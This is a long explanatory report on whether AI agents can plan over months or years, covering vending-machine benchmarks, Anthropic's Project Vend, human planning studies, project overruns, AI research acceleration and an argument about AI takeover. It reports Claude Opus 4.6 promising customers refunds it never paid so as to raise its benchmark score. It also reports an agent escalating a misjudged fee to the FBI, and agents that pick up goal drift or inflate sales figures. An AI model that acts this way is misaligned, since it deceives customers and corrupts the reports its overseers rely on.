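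Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, more than the $844 a person made in a single run. But in its worst run it sold nothing and finished with $476. In one failed run, the agent assumed an order had arrived when it hadn't, decided the business had failed, and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between when these breakdowns happened and when the agent's context window filled up, so forgetting alone doesn't explain them.

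Vending-Bench 2, released in November 2025, lasts a simulated year. Some suppliers overcharge, deliveries arrive late, and customers ask for refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year:

| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | $5,478 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | $8,018 |
| Andon Labs' estimate for a good strategy | about $63,000 |

Both models started with $500 and made a healthy profit, so they could keep a simple business going for a simulated year. But they made a small fraction of what Andon Labs thinks is possible, which suggests that finding a better strategy had replaced staying on track as the main obstacle. These scores predate the models that reached 27 hours in METR's November tests.

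Claude Opus 4.6 earned some of its money by promising customers refunds and not paying them. This improved its result because the test measured its balance after one year. A real shop might lose those customers for good, which would reduce its income for years after the test had ended.

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The first trial lasted about a month in spring 2025 and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a time horizon of about an hour. The shop's value fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost and turned down $100 for a pack of soft drinks that it could have bought for $15.

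The agent also couldn't stick to a strategy. An employee pointed out that a discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when nearly all the customers worked there. The agent agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but it offered them again within days.

A second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used newer Claude models, better tools for tracking stock and costs, and a second agent acting as chief executive. The business expanded to New York and London and mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to procedures, such as requiring the agent to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The chief executive agent helped less, since it approved most requests for lenient treatment. Staff could still talk the agents into bad ideas, including a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price, which a 1958 US law forbids.

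Because so much changed at once, the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the models. Its customers were also unusually playful and enjoyed trying to trick the shopkeeper, and its owner was lenient. The kitchen equipment company's suppliers would be less playful but would have more to gain from a mistake.

### Results that take years

If METR's trend continues at its current pace, AI agents would reach three-year tasks in early 2029. Three years of full-time work is about 6,000 hours, which is 7.8 doublings from 27 hours. Agents would then succeed in half of their attempts at tidy software projects of that size. That would be little evidence of whether an agent could make a company profitable in three years, because METR's scale measures the amount of work in a task and not the wait for results, and an agent running a company has to act before it knows whether customers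 will come back.

The customers and suppliers in Vending-Bench respond in ways set in advance, so the benchmark can test whether an agent keeps to a sensible plan, but not whether the agent foresees how a real market will change. Project Vend had real customers and ran for months.

Nobody has yet been able to complete the full three-year test. The agent would have had to be capable enough to put in charge in late 2023, when the best models could complete software tasks of only a few minutes. If the owners of the kitchen equipment company put one of today's models in charge, they would have a result at the end of 2029, when models of that generation would no longer be available. To tell good planning from luck, they would also need to run the test at many such companies and compare the results with those of human managers at similar ones.

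## How well people and organisations plan

To judge an agent's three years in charge of the kitchen equipment company, the owners would need to know how human managers do at the same job. Nobody has measured that directly. Psychologists have measured how far ahead people look in small games and how well they predict when they will finish their own work. Other researchers have compared the outcomes of thousands of large projects with what their planners promised.

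### How many moves ahead people look

Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, used a version of noughts and crosses in which the first player to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board wins. The rules are quick to learn, but the game has about 12 quadrillion unfinished positions, so nobody can examine them all.

The researchers couldn't observe a person's search directly, so they inferred it from the moves. They wrote a program that scores a position by counting patterns such as three in a row, explores the most promising line first, drops weak branches and sometimes overlooks a pattern. They then adjusted the program to match each player's choices as closely as possible. It correctly predicted about 41% of moves in positions they hadn't used to adjust it.

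By this measure people looked four to six moves ahead, counting both players' moves. After five sessions of play, thirty people looked about one move further ahead than when they started. They also gained 90 points on the Elo scale used in chess, enough to score about 63% against their former selves. Deeper planning accounted for 36 of those points and fewer lapses of attention for 46. Planning depth also rose with practice among 1,000 people who played on a mobile app in their spare time.

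Four to six moves is probably an overestimate, because players report looking less far ahead and the program often keeps searching after its choice is settled, which people tend not to do. Later moves in a plan are also vaguer than the first few. Looking further ahead didn't always help. Players who had 20 seconds per move searched deeper than those who had 5, but they overlooked more patterns and played no better.

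*Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) places the study in a debate over whether expertise comes mostly from searching ahead or from recognising patterns. Kuperwajs and colleagues trace the chess side of this debate to 1946, when Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud. Strong and weak players described similar searches, but the strong players remembered positions better. Later experiments have produced conflicting results. One proposal is that novices become experts by searching deeper, then become grandmasters through pattern recognition. If so, the best human planners stand out more for knowing which moves to examine than for how many they examine.

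### Stopping at the first bad news

People also save effort by not thinking past a loss. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) had 46 volunteers move between six boxes on a screen. Each move brought a fixed gain or loss, and the volunteers had to earn as much as possible in a set number of moves, from two to eight. With eight moves, there are 256 possible sequences.

For one group of volunteers, the largest loss was 140, and an equally good route always avoided it. For the other two groups, the largest loss was 100 or 70, and the best route sometimes went through that loss to reach a gain of 140. The volunteers tended to stop evaluating a sequence when they reached a large loss, and they did so just as much when it cost them money. Forty of the 46 were more likely to stop after a large loss than after other moves. They could accept an early loss in a short sequence,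 but often missed the same opportunity when it came deeper in a long one.

Dislike of losing doesn't explain this tendency to stop thinking. The volunteers weighed losses about 1.4 times as heavily as gains, but the tendency remained after Huys and colleagues allowed for that. People who do this can miss the best branch, unlike alpha-beta pruning, which drops only branches that can't affect the choice. A manager with this habit might reject a new stock system because of a chaotic first month, without working out the savings in the second year.

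### Thinking as much as it is worth

Shallow search can still be sensible, because thinking takes time. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe an approach called resource rationality, which judges a planner by what remains after paying for the thinking. In a simple version, the best planner maximises

expected reward of the chosen plan − c × number of possibilities examined

where c is the cost of examining one more. Suppose comparing another courier would take the manager an hour worth $50. A 10% chance of saving $1,000 makes that worthwhile, since the expected saving is $100. A 2% chance doesn't.

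One experiment of this kind, from 2022, recorded which steps people examined as they planned. Participants planned a spider's route through a web in which each stop hid a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points. They could click on a stop to reveal its value, but each click caused a three-second delay. On average they earned 0.92 points less per round than the best possible strategy would have with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 more than random clicking. When the researchers put the largest gains and losses at the far end of the web and let people click anywhere, most started at the far end and worked back. But participants were biased towards examining stops in the order of travel, even where this had no advantage.

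Similar evidence comes from 12.5 million online chess games, in which players spent longer on positions where thinking would help more, and stronger players did this more. How deeply people plan therefore depends partly on how much effort thinking takes, and an AI that searches further may do so only because searching takes it less effort.

### What the games leave out

In all these experiments, people know the rules, can see every option and learn the result within minutes. Kuperwajs and colleagues say it is an open question whether the findings hold in less controlled settings, and that there is still no detailed theory of how people plan even in chess. Van Opheusden and colleagues limit their model to two-player games without chance.

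A depth of six moves also doesn't correspond to a fixed length of time. A manager who thinks six steps ahead covers a morning if the steps are emails and a year and a half if they are quarters. The games show how people search a problem that someone has already laid out, whereas a company's manager has to decide what the options are and then keep to a plan for years.

### Misjudging one's own deadlines

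Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their final-year theses. Four still hadn't finished two semesters later. The averages for the other 33 were:

| | Days from the survey |
|---|---|
| Prediction if everything went as well as possible | 27.4 |
| Best estimate | 33.9 |
| Prediction if everything went as badly as possible | 48.6 |
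| Actual time | 55.5 |

Only 30% of the students finished by their best-estimate date, and fewer than half finished by even their pessimistic date. The planning fallacy is this tendency to expect one's own project to go to plan despite knowing that most similar projects ran late. The students' estimates were still informative, because those who predicted a later date did finish later. Most of the errors were underestimates, so multiplying every estimate by 1.6 would have removed the average error.

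A second experiment had the same result with everyday tasks such as essays and bicycle repairs. On average, students were 74% certain they would finish their academic tasks by the time they predicted, but they finished 37% of them by then. Students met deadlines set by other people more often than they met their own predictions. Those who had such a deadline expected to finish in 5.9 days and took 11.0, but 81% of them met the deadline.

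To find out why, Buehler and colleagues recorded students thinking aloud as they made predictions. About 71% of their thoughts were about how the work would go, 7% were about past projects and 3% were about what might go wrong. The optimism disappeared in another experiment, where students had to connect their past experience with the prediction. *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes a more systematic way for organisations to do this, which is to find similar projects, compare their results with their estimates, and adjust the new estimate accordingly. If similar websites took 50% longer than planned, the company should allow six months for one that its designer expects to take four.

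People also put off work they meant to do. *The Planning Fallacy* (Brunnermeier, 2008) counts this as part of the same problem, since people miss deadlines or do most of the work at the end. One possible cause is present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. Economists often model it by multiplying all later costs and benefits by a number β below 1.

Suppose reorganising the stockroom takes $100 worth of effort and brings $120 of benefit a month later, and β is 0.7. A month beforehand, both amounts are in the future, so the manager values the job at 0.7 × ($120 − $100) = $14 and plans to do it. When the day comes, the effort counts in full and the value falls to 0.7 × $120 − $100 = −$16. The manager postpones the job, and the same thing happens the next month. With a constant discount factor such as γ, the passing of time alone never reverses such a choice. Someone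 who underestimates the work will also start too late, so a last-minute rush doesn't prove present bias.

### What large projects deliver

Bent Flyvbjerg's research on how big projects perform led to the largest collection of records on them. The Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026) reports the latest figures from his collaborator Alexander Budzier. Half of the projects met their budget, 8% met both budget and schedule, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. Next Big Idea Club's summary of Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner's book *How Big Things Get Done* gives almost the same shares.

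The one-in-200 figure is low partly because a project has to pass three tests to count. If each test were an independent coin toss, only 12.5% of projects would pass all three. A project that opens a day late also counts the same as one that opens five years late.

*The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) covers 2,062 public projects in 104 countries, built between 1927 and 2013. On average, dams cost 85% more than planned, rail lines 40% more and roads 24% more. Rail lines also carried 34% fewer passengers than forecast, while traffic forecasts for roads were fairly accurate. The estimates did not improve over time. With the average rail errors in cost and passenger numbers, a line expected to return $2 for every $1 spent would return about 94 cents, if its first-year traffic is a fair guide to later years.

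The economist Albert Hirschman argued that unexpected benefits tend to make up for unexpected costs. *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2015) tested this on the 327 projects with figures for both costs and benefits, and found that on average costs were 53% above the estimate and benefits 11% below it. Some projects did fit his argument, such as Denmark's Great Belt bridge, which cost 45% more than planned but brought 90% more benefit.

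*What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) reports that nine in ten megaprojects go over budget, and that private ones do too. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) reports the same share for 258 transport projects, and that budgets often leave out unplanned events. These samples cover particular kinds of project, which is probably why overruns are more common in them than in the larger database, where half the projects were on budget.

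### What the overruns prove

A project can overrun even when nobody planned it badly. Flyvbjerg and Bester acknowledge that governments tend to build what looks good on paper, so the projects that go ahead will include a disproportionate share whose estimates were too optimistic by chance, even if every estimate was honest. Buehler and colleagues note that supporters of a project may also deliberately understate its cost to win approval, in which case the published figure was never their real forecast.

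A project can also miss its forecast and still be worth building, as Välilä (2024) argues in *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database*. Suppose planners expect a bridge to cost $100 million and bring $20 million of benefit a year. With the average errors in the data, it costs $143 million and brings $16.6 million a year. Over 25 years, at a discount rate of 4% a year, those benefits are worth about $259 million, so the bridge is still worth building. Benefits exceeded costs in 87.5% of Välilä's simulations of the average project. But the simulations leave out running costs and assume that first-year benefits are at least a tenth of the building cost, which isn't true of many large projects, so they don't show that most projects pay off.

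Chapman (2024), in *Project delivery performance*, objects that outsiders can't check Flyvbjerg's database. The paper instead uses public records on all 138 major road schemes that England's roads agency completed between 2001 and 2016. The median overrun was 2.4%, and 42% of schemes met their budget. The median doesn't reflect the size of the largest overruns, but savings on other schemes outweighed all the overruns combined. Among the 131 schemes with figures for benefits, 93% were worth at least what they cost.

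The well-audited agency's road schemes completed in the second half of the period typically came in 6% under budget, so human planners can do better than the poor average in Flyvbjerg's data. But roads are easier to forecast than dams or railways, and one well-audited agency doesn't represent governments in general.

### How institutions plan beyond one career

The English agency could improve because it kept records. An engineer may see only a few schemes through from first estimate to final result, but the agency saw 138 through in 16 years. It usually evaluated each scheme one or five years after opening, and it reviewed its forecasting methods from time to time. Chapman thinks the most likely causes of the improvement include better estimates, stricter approval and applying lessons from earlier schemes. The agency has changed its name and legal form several times, but it inherited experience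 from predecessors dating back to 1914.

Agreements can also keep a plan going when the people change. In 1871 British Columbia joined Canada on condition that a railway reach the west coast by 1881. The commitment lasted through an economic depression and political changes, and workers drove the last spike in 1885, four years late.

Specialised staff let an organisation work on more of a plan than one person could. The company's lawyer can study a lease while its buyer negotiates with suppliers, although someone still has to notice if the leased space is too small for the stock. Markets also let a plan outlast any one owner. Someone who plants oaks may not live to cut them, but can sell the half-grown trees to a person who will, so the distant harvest has a value today.

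Organisations also abandon plans that a single determined person would have kept. One German supermarket company introduced a new accounting system on schedule, at a cost of half a billion euros, and the system won awards. Fifteen months later a new chief executive scrapped it because it didn't suit the business. Either building the system or scrapping it was a mistake. According to Budzier, warning signs include unfilled key posts, IT projects that don't involve their future users, and above all teams that call their project unique. Such teams stop learning from other people's projects, much as the students ignored their own past.

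Organisations may also stop planning too soon. Most projects spend 3–5% of their cost on planning, while the Project Management Institute reports that projects meeting all three targets spend 20–30%. The higher figure comes from only about 110 projects, chosen because they succeeded, so it isn't clear how much the extra planning contributed.

### Which humans an AI would have to beat

"Better than humans" can mean better than one person, which is a low standard for some parts of planning. For example, multiplying each student's estimate by 1.6 would have predicted thesis completion dates better than the students did, even though this rule can't plan.

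A team of experts with good records is much harder to beat. The English roads agency's budgets, for example, have little bias left for an AI to correct. Comparing individuals can also give a different result from comparing teams, even on the same questions. In the summer 2026 forecasting comparison, the team of bots tied with the team of professionals, although four of the professionals beat every bot.

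A state can raise taxes, pass laws and bind later governments, so what it achieves reflects its powers as well as its planning. An AI might design a better railway than a transport ministry but have no means of building it. Comparing their planning alone would require giving both plans to the same builders.

Any of these planners can also use AI. Budzier puts the productivity gain from generative AI at roughly 40% for individuals but only about 5% for whole companies. Those figures measure output rather than the quality of plans, but they suggest that AI tools have helped individuals more than companies. The kitchen equipment company's owners should compare an agent with the manager they could actually hire, who would probably use AI too. Whether people could keep control of such an agent depends on how it compares with whole organisations that have their own AI tools, so showing that it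 outplans an unaided manager would do very little to answer that question.

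## Advantages AI planners could have over people

An AI system could plan better than people without having better judgement. Developers can run it faster, copy it, and train it on more attempts than a person could make in a lifetime. Each of these advantages could help the agent running the kitchen equipment company, but each also has a bottleneck.

### Thinking faster

Suppose the company wants to launch its own mixer, which would take a human manager 100 working days. The manager spends 20 days comparing factories, negotiating and writing the product page, and the other 80 waiting for samples, a safety certificate and shipping. An agent that thinks 50 times faster does the manager's part in 0.4 days, so the launch takes 80.4 days, only 1.24 times faster overall.

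Computer scientists know this limit as Amdahl's law. If w is the share of the original time spent waiting and k is how many times faster the agent thinks, then

speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/k)

| Share of time spent waiting | Speed-up when thinking is 50 times faster | Speed-up if thinking took no time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | unlimited |
| 2% | 25 | 50 |
| 10% | 8.5 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.96 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.24 | 1.25 |

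The formula assumes that the waiting time is fixed. A planner can sometimes shorten it, for example by ordering samples from five factories at once instead of one after another, though a human manager could do that too. The agent can also use the wait to think. Eighty days at 50 times human speed is 4,000 days of human thought, or about 16 working years. That extra thought might lead to a better mixer, but it would still arrive in about 80 days.

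Measured gains for people who work with AI have been much smaller than AI's advantage in writing speed. In early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR (2026) repeated the trial with later tools and estimated that programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, while new recruits took 4% less. Both estimates are uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. The true gain may be larger, because the second trial missed some of the programmers and tasks that AI helps most.

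### Many copies at once

Training a model is expensive, but its developer can then run as many copies as there are chips for. The company could have one copy negotiate with suppliers while others study prices, customer complaints and the lease. This helps most when the parts of the work don't affect each other.

Copies can also attempt the same problem separately. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

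1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1%, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance and 500 give more than 99%. But someone has to be able to recognise the successful attempt, and copies of one model often make the same mistakes. If the errors in their estimates have a correlation of ρ, then averaging n copies is only as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. At ρ = 0.1, ten copies are worth about five independent estimates, and 10,000 copies are worth only ten. Developers can reduce the correlation by giving copies different instructions or starting points.

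### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down by reaching infinite speed. The agents proved that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In their solution, a vortex spirals inwards and stretches, speeding up without limit while its total energy stays finite.

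OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company started agents on several famous problems at once. For Navier–Stokes, it told some groups to try to prove that flows stay smooth and others to try to disprove it. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them this result, and encouraged different groups to try different approaches. Later it used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others.

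The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. That is up to 880,000 agent-hours, as many hours as one person works in 440 years. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 40 tokens a second each, about twelve times as fast as a person speaks. OpenAI researchers estimated that the effort cost millions of dollars, according to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*.

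People made several of the most important planning decisions. They chose the problems, noticed that the first result made Navier–Stokes promising, and decided when groups should share ideas. How independently the agents found their approach is also disputed. Scientific American reports that the proof followed a method similar to one the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been using. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release.

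The task also suited large numbers of agents because a proof can be checked as soon as it is written. Another OpenAI model took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If thousands of agents had followed wrong ideas, they would have wasted only computing time. Ten thousand agents could write 10,000 plans for the kitchen equipment company, but no program could identify which would work, and the owners could carry out only one.

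### Coordinating the copies

A group of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10,000 agents form about 50 million. The Navier–Stokes agents sent 2.7 million messages, or about three per agent per hour. Even if each message had connected a new pair, only about 5% of the pairs would have been connected. Nor could an agent have read everything. If each agent wrote a 1,000-token report every hour, the reports would fill ten context windows of a million tokens each, every hour. Large groups therefore depend on summaries, which can leave out what another agent needs.

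Duplicated work in mathematics wastes only computing time. In the company, two copies might promise the same last 40 mixers to different hotels, so they would have to check a shared stock record before promising anything. Making these checks and waiting for one another reduces the copies' advantage in speed.

Agents that read each other's work might also pick up bad habits. In the *Inherited Goal Drift* experiments, agents often drifted from their goal after reading the record of a weaker agent that had drifted, and cheating might spread in the same way.

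The company's copies could have the same problem if one of them counted unshipped orders as sales to reach its monthly target. Other copies that read its reports might do the same, and a copy assigned to audit the figures might accept them. The owners would need a check that doesn't depend on the copies' judgement, such as comparing reported sales with the courier's records.

### Sharing what one copy learns

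If a developer trains a model to negotiate, every copy has the skill, whereas a manager who becomes good at negotiating can't transfer the skill to a colleague. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) counts this knowledge sharing among the key advantages of future AI. But as long as a working agent's weights are frozen, it can share what it has learned only in writing, as the Navier–Stokes groups did.

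Much of what the company's agent learns would also be little use elsewhere. A copy at a shoe shop has no use for information about which hotel pays late, and the company's owners wouldn't want a competitor's copy to have it. Sharing is also risky because a false belief about customers, once trained into a model, affects every company that uses the model, rather than just one company as a manager's false belief would.

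### Comparing more plans

A human manager might seriously compare ten plans, while an agent could compare 10,000. How much this helps depends on how well it can tell them apart. Suppose the profits of possible plans follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ, and the planner's predictions have a correlation of ρ with the true profits. If the planner picks the plan with the best prediction out of n, its expected advantage over an average plan is

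ρ × σ × m(n)

where m(n) is how far above average the best of n random draws typically lies, in standard deviations. It is 1.54 for ten plans, 2.51 for 100 and 3.85 for 10,000. With σ = $100,000, the expected advantage is:

| Plans compared | Perfect predictions (ρ = 1) | Good predictions (ρ = 0.8) | Poor predictions (ρ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $154,000 | $123,000 | $46,000 |
| 100 | $251,000 | $201,000 | $75,000 |
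| 10,000 | $385,000 | $308,000 | $116,000 |

A manager who compares ten plans and predicts well does slightly better than an agent that compares 10,000 and predicts poorly. If both predict equally well, the agent gains two and a half times as much as the manager. These estimates assume that the plans' values follow a bell curve, so they may understate the value of a wide search if a few unusual plans are far better than all the others.

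### Keeping to one goal

A human manager may put off reorganising the stockroom, lose interest or leave for another job. An agent with a constant discount factor has no present bias to make it postpone work, and it doesn't need to change jobs for the sake of a career. In principle, it could work towards the same profit target every day for three years.

There is little evidence of such steadiness so far. The agent in Project Vend agreed to stop giving staff discounts and offered them again within days. The agents that had six days to write an AI paper gave up their most ambitious aims on the first day. The Navier–Stokes agents worked for much of a week on one problem, but people sent them new prompts along the way. Over three years, the company would probably replace the model itself several times, and each new model would depend on the previous one's notes.

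Steadiness can also do harm. An agent that keeps trying to sell mixers to hotels after they have stopped buying may lose more money than a manager who gets discouraged and tries something else.

### Practice beyond a human lifetime

AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in about nine hours to learn chess. A person who played ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many. Practice on this scale is possible only when attempts are quick.

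Practice also lets a system go beyond its human examples, because training on outcomes rewards whatever works. Suppose records from many companies show what managers did with slow-selling stock:

| Response | Share of managers | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Discount it | 70% | $1,000 |
| Keep it at full price | 29% | $500 |
| Bundle it with a popular product | 1% | $3,000 |

A perfect imitator copies these proportions, so it bundles the stock 1% of the time and makes $875 on average. Its training never takes profit into account. An agent trained by RL would learn to bundle more often, because bundling earns more than the agent's average, and could eventually make close to $3,000 each time. It might also find a response that no manager had tried, if it sometimes experiments.

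An imitator can still do better than the people it copies. If it always chose the most common response, it would make $1,000, more than the average manager. *Transcendence* (2024) trained a model on chess games by players rated no higher than 1,000, and it played at about 1,500 when it always chose its most likely move. Different players make different mistakes, so the most common move is often better than a typical player's. Choosing the most common response doesn't help when most people make the same mistake, as the managers do by not bundling.

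In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind trained one network to predict human experts' moves and another with the same design through self-play. The self-play network was worse at predicting human moves, but within 24 hours of training it beat the network trained to predict them.

### What games show

StarCraft II, a video game about building bases and commanding armies, is more like business than Go is, because players can't see most of what their opponent is doing. In *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) first trained DeepMind's AlphaStar to imitate human games, which made it better than 84% of ranked players. After reinforcement learning, it was better than 99.8%, even though DeepMind had limited how quickly AlphaStar could act.

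Ordinary self-play can cycle through the same strategies in a game like StarCraft II, as it would in rock-paper-scissors, because each new strategy beats the last but loses to an older one. DeepMind therefore trained AlphaStar against a league of agents, including some trained only to find weaknesses in the others.

In Diplomacy, players negotiate in private and need allies to win. *Human-Level Play in the Game of Diplomacy by Combining Language Models with Strategic Reasoning* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Meta's Cicero. Cicero predicted the other players' moves partly from their messages, planned its own moves, and wrote messages to fit the plan. In 40 online games, it scored 25.8% on average, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than once.

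Self-play alone wouldn't have been enough for Cicero, since agents that practise only with each other can develop habits that people don't understand or trust. Meta kept Cicero's play close to human play by training it on recorded games. Cicero was an excellent player, but its lead over people was much smaller than AlphaZero's.

All three systems played games with fixed rules, so their developers could simulate the games exactly. An attempt took minutes or hours and cost little, except when it needed real people, and the score at the end was clear. The kitchen equipment company's competitors invent new tactics, its plan takes three years to produce a result, and its owners care about more than profit. The victories therefore show that AI can outplan people when practice is quick and inexpensive, but they are weaker evidence about plans that are hard to practice.

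An AI can still have weaknesses after vast practice. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) trained a program that beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, in more than 97% of their games. It won by steering KataGo into unusual positions where KataGo blundered, not by being good at Go. A competitor might find similar weaknesses in an agent that runs a company.

### AI that speeds up AI research

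AI could also help developers build better planners sooner. If a model speeds up AI research, its successor arrives earlier and can speed up the research further. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* examined whether this has begun.

METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewing staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the models' scores on an index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR estimates overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

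METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it is very unsure of the figure. By that estimate, if the pace doubled, it would have risen by only 20% without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. According to CNA, AI mostly assisted human researchers and couldn't yet make major contributions by itself to the most important stages of training. But Rodriguez, who presents a podcast for 80,000 Hours, notes that by August Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year.

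Ord reads the benchmark scores differently. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a single jump in ability. Allowing for that, Ord estimates that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores weren't METR's main evidence. Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing it could show other companies how to go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

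There are other reasons for caution. The acceleration looks smaller when Anthropic's models are compared with rivals' models rather than its own earlier ones, and METR says the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. New training methods can also speed up progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. But developers introduced reasoning models during METR's baseline period, so these models don't readily explain the further acceleration after October 2025.

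The index also covers only tasks that are easy to grade. Naam argues that benchmarks overstate progress on real work, but uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published figures comparable to OpenAI's and Google's. Anthropic's staff guessed in informal polls that AI let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave these guesses very little weight, partly because one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to the whole company.

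Faster coding speeds up research less than proportionally, because research also involves choosing ideas and waiting for experiments. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, estimates that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, if the new code is as useful per line as the old. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that making all staff work four times as fast would make AI progress only 1.75 times as fast. In Amdahl's formula, that corresponds to 43% of the process not speeding up at all. If this share stayed fixed, even infinitely fast staff would make progress only 2.3 times as fast.

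Whether the loop could run away depends on how long each round takes. Suppose one generation of AI takes 12 months to build and each generation halves the time needed for the next. The build times (12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on) add up to 24 months, so in theory there would be infinitely many generations within two years. If training and testing always take at least three months, there would be only four in that time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that this kind of runaway growth requires the time per round to shrink rapidly towards zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential without such shrinking, for example if each generation brings a larger improvement than the last.

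METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the study. A bottleneck for long-term planners is easier to foresee, because it takes a long time to learn whether a new model runs companies better. Faster research could within months produce a model that is better at tasks with checkable answers, but it wouldn't shorten that wait.

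## Whether better long-range planning would give much power

If faster research does produce an agent that plans better than any human manager, how much power it gains from this would depend on how often better long-range plans lead to better results. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman (2022) argue that better plans would seldom lead to better results, because the world is too unpredictable.

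### The argument from unpredictability

Barak and Edelman accept that AI may far surpass people in many fields and that someone may build an AI with long-term goals. But they doubt that only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful in several key fields. An AI trying to take control would face people with strong AI tools. If AIs with short-term goals are about as useful as AIs with long-term ones, those people could compete with it.

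They call a goal short-term if others can judge the work on its merits once it is finished. Designing a bridge is short-term, even if the bridge stands for a century, because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. A strategy to maximise a company's value over ten years is long-term, because nobody can assess it with confidence until the company has carried it out.

Barak and Edelman's main premise is that additional skill helps less as the horizon grows. Predictions become less accurate with distance until they are no better than a simple rule, such as expecting the historical average. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's advice to forecasters to skip questions that a rule of thumb can answer and questions that nobody can answer, and to work on those in between. An AI's advantage would be largest on those middle questions.

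The other premises are about how developers build AI:

- If any step can lead to a dead end, the useful signal from RL shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, so developers will train many powerful systems on short-term objectives.
- A system trained that way has no reason to sacrifice one task for the sake of later ones. A coding AI that writes its own tests could write a faulty one, accept a low score today and pass easily ever after, but this never pays if training rewards each task separately.
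- Developers may be able to extract useful short-term parts from an AI that has long-term goals.
- Limits on data and computing power may prevent an AI from improving itself indefinitely by rewriting its own code.

Barak and Edelman conclude that an AI engineer will be much more useful than an AI chief executive. Their thought experiment compares a firm that has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers to a firm run entirely by AI. In the first, an AI adviser might recommend selling a mixer at a loss to gain market share, and the owners could check whether the share rose. In the second, the AI chief executive might choose a strategy that resembles a queen sacrifice in chess, justified only by an enormous tree of moves and replies. The owners would have to follow it blindly for years. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies work outside games.

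### Evidence from Swedish leaders

If long-range strategy rewarded the ability to process information, they argue, the people who set it should be exceptionally good at processing information. They use scores from the Swedish army's entrance tests, where the average is about 5 and the standard deviation about 2:

| Occupation (Swedish men) | Average score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
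| Doctors | 7.4 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 675 |

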